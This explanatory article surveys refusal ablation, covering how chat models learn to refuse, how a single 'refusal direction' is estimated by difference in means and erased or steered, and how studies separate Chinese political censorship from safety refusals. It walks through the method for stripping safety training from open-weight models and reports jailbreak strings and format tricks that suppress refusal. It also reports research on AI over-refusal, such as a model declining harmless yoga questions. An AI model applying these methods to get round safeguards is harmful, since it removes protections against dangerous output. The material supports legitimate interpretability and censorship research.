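# Refusal ablation: removing state censorship and safety training from open-weight language models

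## How chat models learn to refuse, and what a direction is

Refusal ablation is the editing of a language model so that it stops declining requests. People do it to open-weight models, whose learned parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Their reasons vary because chat models decline very different things. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. When asked to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square, the center of the protests that the Chinese army crushed in June 1989, R1 replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) recorded that reply and found that R1 still behaves this way when it runs on a private machine. R1 also declines to explain how to make a weapon for a violent attack, as does every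 major model, according to the paper.

The refusal about the weapon is a safety refusal, which developers train into the model to prevent harm. The refusal about the square is a political refusal, though it is worded like a safety refusal. A political refusal is state-mandated when law or official policy requires it, as Chinese rules do for some subjects.

Political censorship and safety refusals can both be close to total in a single model. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) gave Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests. An automated judge counted refusals on 92% of the political prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. Its "refusals" include state-aligned answers, which don't decline the prompt but repeat an official account or leave out what contradicts it. Some of the 340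 prompts are also harmful by ordinary standards (incitement to insurrection, for example), and the researchers consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40% on this set reasonable. Naseh and colleagues had the same problem with a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, where an OpenAI model declined about 83%. A raw count of declined political prompts therefore overstates censorship unless the prompts that any developer would want declined are removed first.

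### How post-training teaches refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in text containing trillions of them. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has few settled rules about what to refuse. Post-training then teaches the model how to respond. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training as the stage where its two open-weight models learned to refuse.

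In the basic method, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and continue training the model on the pairs. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model learns to associate refusing with the harmless phrases in these requests as well as the harmful ones. This causes over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are harmless by the developer's own standard.

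How much over-refusal a model ends up with depends on the method of teaching. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the same base models and taught refusal in three ways: by imitation of example answers, by imitation of answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by preferences, where training favors the better of two answers. Before any of this, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 66% of a set of harmful requests. Imitation brought that down to 34%, reasoning to 7% and preferences to 1%. But on 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, refusals rose from 6% to 60%, 43% and 34% respectively. Google's Gemma-2-9B came out of the reasoning method with under 1% over-refusal, so the price is not fixed. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. Preference training needs pairs of answers, and for that reason it ran on a different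 and smaller set of prompts.)

It is less clear how R1 acquired its political refusals. Naseh and colleagues suspect they come from choices made during training or alignment. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but on censored prompts it leaves the reasoning empty and immediately gives a stock reply, as one would expect if it had memorized the reply during training.

### Why the knowledge usually stays

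A model that has been taught to decline a question can still contain the answer. Jain and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that it rarely alters, in a passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Pretraining* (2025) expresses the same view in the phrase "alignment is not unlearning".

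Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence for this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find where a model stores facts, they ran it on a true statement and a false one, copied pieces of internal activity from the true run into the false run, and noted which pieces changed the model's answer from false to true. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The statements covered plain facts, such as which country a city is in, so the result applies to political facts only by analogy.

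Behavioral evidence suggests that censored models still contain political facts they usually withhold. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same censored questions. On the treatment of Uyghurs, for instance, the models mostly produced falsehoods but occasionally gave a correct, specific answer, which is hard to explain if the information is missing. The researchers favored questions with such mixed results, so their findings are weaker evidence about questions that a model always declines. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 politically sensitive prompts in an English set with accurate detail, but declined questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

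García-Ferrero and colleagues note that removing a refusal cannot bring out information that the training text never contained. Developers can also leave material out on purpose, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training text for its gpt-oss models.

### Downloaded weights and hosted filters

People who use a chatbot through a website only exchange text with it, while anyone who downloads the weights has the model's numbers and access to every intermediate result it computes with them. That person can train the model further, overwrite some of the numbers, or change the intermediate results as the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models for this reason. OpenAI acknowledges that after publishing weights it can neither add protections to the copies nor revoke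 access to them.

A hosted model often has a filter outside its weights, in addition to its trained refusals. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the filter on DeepSeek's own service. It checks each user message against a list of keywords. If one matches, a second model receives the question, the answer and a set of written standards, and judges whether the service should retract the answer. One standard requires compliance with local policies and laws, and another forbids help with violent crime, so the same filter serves both political and safety purposes. On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, the filter cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised outright rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. A copy of R1 running on someone's own computer has no such filter unless that person builds one.

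Measurements of what a model refuses can depend on how the model is accessed. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 purely financial questions as "high risk" when the researchers used Moonshot's own service, but answered all 20 when they sent the same questions through an intermediary. Refusals that depend on the access route cannot come from the weights alone, and no edit to the weights would remove them. Refusal ablation concerns the refusals that remain when the weights run by themselves.

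### Activations, directions and angles

Inside the model, each token of the text becomes a long list of numbers, a vector. In the gpt-oss models the list has 2,880 entries. The model passes it through a stack of layers (36 in the larger gpt-oss model), and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + what the layer adds

This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Anything a layer contributes to a refusal must therefore pass through the residual stream to reach later layers and the output.

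According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), it is widely hypothesized that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a vector of length 1, which indicates which way to go but not how far.

Suppose each activation had only two entries, like a point on a map given by its steps east and north. Suppose also that the activations average (2, 1) for requests the model answers and (5, 5) for requests it refuses. Going from the first average to the second takes 3 steps east and 4 north, a straight-line distance of 5. Dividing both steps by 5 gives the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which is the refusal direction. The method of subtracting one average from the other is called difference in means.

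The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one of the vectors is a direction, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it. The refused average extends 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along the refusal direction, and the answered average extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Directional ablation removes this part of each vector. Subtracting 7 times the direction from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and subtracting 2 times the direction from (2, 1) leaves the same vector. The two averages are now equal, although individual requests still differ. Activation steering instead adds a positive or negative multiple of the direction to push activations toward refusal or away from it.

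Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). If political refusals average (6, −2) on the map, the direction from the answered average to that point is (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the refusal direction. Ablating the refusal direction therefore leaves the gap between political refusals and answered requests unchanged at 5. Ablation would close the gap completely if the cosine were 1, and would leave four fifths of it if the cosine were 0.6.

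Real activation spaces have far more dimensions than a map. In 2,880 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a modest cosine can be well above chance. Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal directions that imitation training and preference training had produced in Gemma-2-9B, and found that the cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the later layers. Those directions are closely related but not identical. A cosine also doesn't determine what a model will do, because later layers respond to activations in complicated ways. Four fifths of a gap might be enough to trigger a refusal, or it might be too little.

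### Reading a concept and changing behavior

Researchers use directions to read a model's activations and to intervene on them. A probe reads activations. It is a small classifier that takes them as input and predicts something about the text or the coming response. For example, the probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) is a single linear layer that predicts from a model's activations whether the model is about to refuse. To intervene, researchers change the activations and see whether the response changes.

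A probe can score perfectly without showing that a model represents the concept being tested. Frank trained probes to tell politically sensitive prompts from matched neutral ones, and they scored 100% in all nine models. Probes that separated prompts about food from prompts about technology also scored 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers for each, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. A harder test is to train a probe on some political subjects and try it on a subject left out of training. Probes trained on the real labels pass this test, unlike those trained on shuffled labels, so the models do represent political sensitivity as a general concept.

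A model can recognize a subject as sensitive without refusing to discuss it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also carries the political signal, yet it refused none of Frank's political prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank distinguishes detection, the model's recognition of a sensitive subject, from routing, the learned step from recognition to a kind of response. A similar distinction seems to apply to harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

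Interventions provide better evidence, but its strength also varies. In a second paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank swapped the activation of one small component between a sensitive prompt and a matched neutral one, and measured how the probability of a given continuation changed. A shift shows that the component carries something relevant to that measure, but not that it determines the response. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the most influential component clearly affected the internal measures, but the model still refused all 30 test prompts when that component was disabled. A much broader intervention reduced the number of refusals to 18. Showing that a direction controls refusal therefore requires evidence that intervening on it changes what the model writes.

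Arditi and colleagues found such evidence for refusal as a whole, showing that erasing one direction stops refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models. They estimated the direction from harmful and harmless instructions, and community tools use much the same method. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared a recent Qwen model with a community version edited in this way and found that every refusal on the history of 1989 had also disappeared, which one would not expect from such an edit. Political and safety refusals may share one mechanism, so that removing one necessarily removes the other, or they may be distinct and the edit too coarse to separate them.

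## Telling state censorship from harm prevention

Before researchers can ask whether political and safety refusals share a mechanism, they must sort refusals into the two kinds. Many are easy to classify, such as DeepSeek-R1's refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square (political) and to explain how to make a weapon (safety). Others are harder because reasonable people could put them in either category. Examples include refusals to write a call to protest, excuse a riot, repeat a claim that some democracies outlaw, or mock a foreign king.

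The definitions of state censorship and harm prevention overlap whenever a government counts political speech as a harm. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by who demanded the restriction, by the values of whoever is judging it, and by how the model behaves when the request changes.

### What Chinese rules require

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) define censorship by its source, as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits inciting subversion or separatism, harming the nation's image and undermining social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion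 or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator before launch. The regulator counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

The detailed tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

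Its Appendix A lists 31 risks under five headings, mixing political content with ordinary harms. The first heading, content that violates socialist core values, covers subversion of state power, damage to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, and "violence, obscenity, or pornography". The next three cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven violations of other people's rights such as defamation. The last covers two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical information.

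The standard also sets refusal rates. Its main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. To check this under Appendix B, a company builds one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. The first bank must cover all 17 risks under the headings on core values and discrimination. The second must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to discuss Chinese history at all would fail. Appendix B is labelled "for reference", which makes the percentages look more like a recommended test than a legal minimum, and CSET considers it unclear how enforceable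 the stricter parts of the standard are.

The main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of the 31 risks, and it counts only content "directly output by the model", before any further processing. A company can't meet that requirement with a filter on its website, so it has a reason to train the restrictions into the weights, where they remain after someone downloads the model.

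Classifying restrictions by their source, though, counts too much as political censorship. The Chinese state requires models to refuse to write pornography and terrorist propaganda, just as it requires refusals about Tiananmen. Germany and France outlaw Holocaust denial, so a company that trains its model to decline such material to comply with those laws is also practicing censorship by Pan and Xu's definition. Some people will accept that conclusion, but the definition then covers a good deal of harm prevention.

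### Do the rules explain the refusals?

Sorting refusals by source also requires knowing why a model refuses, and outsiders rarely do. Pan and Xu looked for the rules' influence by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

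Pan and Xu then considered other explanations for the gap. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was far smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which counts against Chinese-language training text as the explanation. The gap also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas it should have persisted if Chinese companies simply built weaker or more cautious models. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. These results fit the regulatory explanation, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that they do not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

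A state can also influence a model without ordering anything. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* whose researchers found Chinese state media in a public training dataset. They then trained a Meta model further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, and nearly 80% of the time it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than before. A definition based on compulsion doesn't cover that tilt, because it came from a government's influence but not from a legal mandate.

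### The values of whoever is judging

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, doubt that anything about a restriction itself distinguishes censorship from safety training. They argue that both have the same objective, to stop a model from producing what its trainer doesn't want. People tend to say "censorship" when they find a restriction undesirable, so the choice of word "depends on the values of the observer". Cyberey and Evans therefore use "censorship" for all the refusals they study, including refusals of plainly harmful requests, without necessarily implying disapproval.

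This describes the dispute over protest well. An official in Beijing can regard a refusal to help organize a march as protecting public order, while the would-be organizer regards it as censorship. But people with very different politics agree that a model should decline to help with a nerve agent, so not every case is open to dispute. Where people do disagree, a researcher can still choose a standard, publish it and apply it consistently.

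The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, takes its standard from international human rights law in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty says that laws against criticizing the government are incompatible with it. The Board has also held that companies should remove content that incites violence. By this standard, a model should help with a peaceful call to protest or a rude poem about a king, but should refuse to incite a riot.

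Speech that democracies ban is harder to classify. The covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred, which covers part of what German and French law forbids, but lawyers disagree about how far this requirement applies to merely denying historical facts. China has also not fully accepted the standard, since it signed the covenant but never ratified it.

### Masking the politics

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues tried to identify censorship from behavior alone in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025). They treat censorship as the part of refusal caused by a prompt's political sensitivity. Half of their 3,600 prompts come from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half come from a public list of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model adapted to other countries, including the United States,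 Italy and Israel.

To mask the political intent, the researchers used GPT-4o to reduce each prompt to its topics, then asked the model, in fixed wording, whether it can answer questions about those topics. The question is harmless, so they count any refusal to answer it as censorship. Their results for seven models follow.

| Model | Refusals, politics explicit | Refusals, politics masked | Failed outputs, politics masked |
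|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0% |

A failed output is irrelevant, nonsensical or a repetition of the prompt, and the refusal rates leave failures out. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 actively apply censorship. (The "R1" here is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.)

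The 26.7% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B can't support that conclusion because it excludes failed outputs. On masked prompts, 87.11% of the model's outputs were failures, 3.45% complete refusals, 0.31% partial refusals and 9.14% answers. The table's 26.7% is the complete refusals divided by the 12.90% of outputs that weren't failures, and there is no reason to think those outputs are typical. As a share of all outputs, Llama's complete refusals come to 3.45%, less than for Qwen, Mixtral or GPT-4o, and its main problem seems to have been handling the question at all.

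The DeepSeek model had no failures, so its 11.8% is more reliable, but that figure counts only complete refusals. The model also gave partial refusals, which mix reluctance with some help, to 6.5% of the masked prompts, for a total of 18.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek started from, refused 0.9% completely and 19.9% partially, for a total of 20.8%. The DeepSeek version is therefore not the more restrictive of the two when partial refusals are included.

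Masking also removes the harm in a prompt along with its political intent. For example, it turns a request for help inciting a riot into a question about whether the model can discuss riots. Refusals should then fall whether they were political or protective. Yadav and colleagues interpret the change in refusals inconsistently. They first propose that a fall in refusals suggests censorship, but later take the refusals that survive masking as the evidence of censorship.

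In another experiment, they edited the activations of two small models instead of the wording of the prompts. They used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier would need to recognize a concept. To separate politics from harm, they fitted it on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 harmful but nonpolitical prompts about taboo subjects. After the edit, refusals of the original prompts fell from 63% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B.

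This is better evidence of political refusal, because the harmful content was still in the prompt. But it is unclear what else the edit did. LlamaGuard 3, a Meta model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, produced only failures after the same edit to its activations. Refusal rates leave out failures, so the drop to 15% doesn't show how many prompts Llama answered sensibly. Before the edit, LlamaGuard 3 had also flagged 44% of the original prompts as unsafe, so models may have refused many of them for ordinary safety reasons.

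### Changing the country

A cleaner test keeps the request and changes the country. Frank paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with prompts of the same structure about events elsewhere. The counterpart of Tiananmen is Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers killed four students during a protest in 1970, and that of Xinjiang is the American internment of people of Japanese descent. Describing one massacre of protesters is about as dangerous as describing another, so a model that refuses only to prevent harm should treat both alike. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not its counterpart.

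Each topic appears at four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative. Frank reports that Chinese models refuse by topic, declining even the neutral question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refuses only heated framings, such as the assertion that Xi Jinping is an authoritarian dictator. Its refusals look like caution about inflammatory language, while those of the Chinese models look like a ban on the subject.

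The idea is useful, but the evidence about Phi-4-mini is thin. The model refused none of the 32 English prompts, neutral or provocative. Its few refusals came from a set of 16 Chinese prompts that included only the two most provocative levels. It might also have refused neutral questions in Chinese.

Small samples can make this comparison badly misleading, as Frank found when screening 46 models for how much more often they censored the Chinese prompts than their counterparts. The first round used eight prompts of each kind, so a single response could move the result by 12.5 percentage points. In that round, the gap was 88 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 75 for a version of DeepSeek V3 and 61 for MiniMax. With 32 prompts of each kind, those gaps fell to 9, −3 and 0, while the gap for Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74.

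In the larger round, 38 models gave usable results and only four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Another 29 were within 10 points of zero, including the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But when Frank ran Qwen3-8B separately, it refused 12.5% of the English prompts, so the 74-point gap probably depends on how the screen ran or scored the model.

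### Help with collective action

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, applied the same idea to requests for practical help. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity. Every request comes in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government differ. Half ask for help organizing other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half ask for help with research or writing the user will do alone. The requests are also split evenly between supporting a government policy and opposing it.

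Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together to act. The models' refusals had a similar pattern. They refused 60% of the organizing requests and 33% of the solitary ones, a difference of 27 points, whereas opposing the government instead of supporting it raised the refusal rate by 15 points. They even refused 54% of requests to organize in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. Organizing an apolitical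 community activity raised the rate by only 8 points, so a general reluctance to help people organize can't explain much of the effect.

The models were also less selective than the social media censors. They refused 42% of the requests that criticized a government policy without organizing anyone, even though they could distinguish these from requests that mobilized people. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labeled 95% of the purely critical requests as non-mobilizing.

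The evidence was much weaker for a general China effect, in which Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics of any kind. To test this, the researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful nonpolitical ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points wider on the political requests. But of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models Chinese, about 24% produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate falls to −0.9 points.

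This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who mostly asked for facts about Chinese politics. The Chinese models differ from American ones in how they treat China, but the political requests in this test were for help with things like rigging elections and staging coups, which American developers also want their models to refuse.

It remains unclear how much of this behavior is in the weights. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's own content filter as refusals, so their experiments can't separate the filter's effect from the model's. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had a smaller version of the same gap, together refusing 37% of the requests set in China and 22% of the others. The four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers when the requests were in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, and a count of explicit refusals misses these deflections.

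### When Western models refuse

Changing the country in a request can show that politics affects a refusal, but not why. The four American models in the same experiment refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, though Chinese law doesn't require American companies to do so. One possible reason is the risk to the user, since organizing a peaceful march is far more likely to lead to arrest in Beijing than in Toronto. If that is the reason, the two requests differ in potential harm, and the refusal is a safety refusal.

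The Oversight Board found a similar pattern when it asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and poems criticizing governments. The models refused 34% of the requests about China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, and 14% of those about five freer countries. The Board explains in *An Export We Don’t Want* that it chose the first five because they enforce laws that criminalize criticism of the authorities. Refusals varied widely by model. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, but wrote every flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

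The models' explanations don't establish the cause. Claude Opus 4 mentioned possible risks to individuals, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other replies cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models would then criticize Trump or King Charles without mentioning it. The Oversight Board considers such explanations unreliable and says it can't determine the cause, which could be training text, alignment methods, deliberate restrictions or some combination.

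The three ways of drawing the line therefore give different answers about these refusals. The Board sent its queries from Australia, where no known legal order requires an American model to refuse to criticize the Thai king, so the refusals aren't state censorship when judged by source. They are an unjustified restriction under the Board's human rights standard, and the Board calls them possible "censorship-by-proxy". They are political when judged by behavior, since the model writes the same flyer about another king. The case also matters for refusal ablation because it shows that political refusals in open-weight models aren't limited to Chinese ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, refused all the flyers about Xi and the Thai and Cambodian kings. Noels and colleagues (2025) also found refusals and omissions about political figures in models from Western countries, China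 and Russia, mostly tailored to each developer's domestic audience.

A refusal can also have a sound protective purpose and still be politically slanted. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that three older models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused requests for election disinformation much more often when the request specified a right-wing persona than a left-wing one. Developers have good reason to make models refuse such requests, but preventing harm doesn't explain the difference.

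Prompts that ask a model to incite violence are a poor way to test whether political refusals and harm refusals are separate inside the model, although some published sets of political prompts contain them. If a model refuses to incite a riot in Beijing but agrees to incite one in Seattle, politics is clearly involved. If it refuses both, harm alone could explain the result, but the Beijing prompt might also have triggered a political refusal, and the comparison can't show whether it did. Factual questions and lawful requests that a model answers for one country and declines for another are much better tests.

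## The evidence that one direction controls refusal

The idea that a single direction controls refusal dates from April 27, 2024, when Arditi and colleagues previewed their paper in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters: four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of 01.AI's Yi, two of Google's Gemma and five of Meta's Llama. Nearly half of these models are Chinese, but the researchers studied harmful requests and did not test subjects that China censors.

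### Estimating and erasing the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues gathered harmful and harmless requests. They discarded any harmful request that the model answered and any harmless one that it refused, which left two clean groups. They averaged the activations in each group and took the difference in means:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered), scaled to length 1

A model produces activations at many layers and token positions, and each gives a slightly different r. The researchers computed many candidates, kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests, and ran the final tests on requests they had not used before. Because they chose the direction partly for its effect on refusal, their results show that such a direction exists in each model, but not that any difference in means would work.

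Directional ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·r)r

In the earlier map example, where r was (0.6, 0.8), ablation turned h = (2, 1) into h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The same is true for any h, because r has length 1 and the subtracted part is therefore exactly h's component along r. A second ablation would change nothing.

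If refusal depends on how far a model's activations extend along r, ablating r should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding a multiple of r to the activations should make it refuse harmless ones.

### The two tests

Arditi and colleagues scored responses in two ways. The refusal score is the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as free of harmful content.

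Ablating the direction in Llama-3 8B reduced its refusal score on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The gap between the two final scores means that at least 14% of the responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the classifier considered harmful, so a model that has stopped refusing doesn't always provide what the user asked for. Counting refusal phrases also misses some censorship, because a state-aligned answer counts as compliance.

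In the other test, they added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) repeated both tests on three newer models, but they subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction instead of erasing it. Llama Guard 2 again judged the responses to harmful requests.

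| Model | Unsafe responses to harmful requests, before | After subtracting the direction | Refusals of harmless requests, before | After adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 80% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 85% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 83% | 0.5% | 98.5% |

These effects are very large for such a simple intervention. Arditi and colleagues also found that certain strings of text that stop an unedited model from refusing suppress the signal along the same direction. This suggests that the direction matters in ordinary use as well as when the activations are artificially changed.

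The researchers also tested whether the edit damaged the models' general ability. They made the same projection permanent in the weights and ran the edited models on standard benchmarks. Scores hardly changed on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The edited models consistently lost a few points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Some of that loss may come from the missing caution itself, because the benchmark covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious answer is often correct. These benchmarks don't cover everything a user might care about, but the results rule out the possibility that the models stopped refusing because the edit had broken them.

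### What the claim covers

A direction "mediates" refusal if whatever causes the refusal works through that direction. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary by removing it and checking whether the model stops refusing. Addition tests whether it is sufficient by adding it and checking whether the model refuses requests that give it no reason to refuse. Passing both tests is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, much better than a probe could give, but only for the models, requests and instructions the researchers tried.

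A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and Meta's default one for Llama-2 told the model to avoid harmful content. Edited Llama-2 models produced harmful answers far less often with that prompt than without it, plausibly because the edit removes a trained tendency to refuse but leaves the model able to follow an instruction to decline.

The single-direction account also fits some model families better than others. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares models before and after alignment training. It subtracts the change that training makes on all kinds of prompts, which leaves the change specific to safety prompts. If refusal training mainly builds one direction, the strongest direction in what remains should match the one that Arditi's method finds. The cosine similarity between the two, averaged over layers, was 0.86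 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 for Qwen-2.5-7B. So a good part of what training changed in Qwen lies outside that direction, although the cosine reached 0.80 at the best layer. A model's age may also matter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that removing directions left more refusals in some, but not all, recent models than in their predecessors.

Another limit is that the estimated direction depends on the category of requests used. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeatedly drew small samples of requests from a single category, such as hate speech, and estimated a direction from each sample. Within a category the directions had an average cosine above 0.95, so the choice of requests made little difference. Directions from different categories agreed less well, so a direction estimated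 from requests about crime mainly represents refusal of requests about crime.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that when the answer format changes, hazardous questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refuses barely activate the refusal direction, and the model rarely refuses them. The questions are equally hazardous in both formats, so the direction doesn't simply measure how dangerous a request is.

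### What steering acts on inside the model

Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction controls refusal but did not explain how. Cheng and colleagues tried to find out by tracing the effect of a steering vector through the later layers. They ran each model on the same prompt with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection between components pushed the next token toward the steered response. They did this at every position in the response where the steered and unsteered models would have written different tokens.

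Between 8 and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The remaining connections alone produced almost none of it. Steering therefore works through a fairly specific set of connections rather than through small changes across the whole model.

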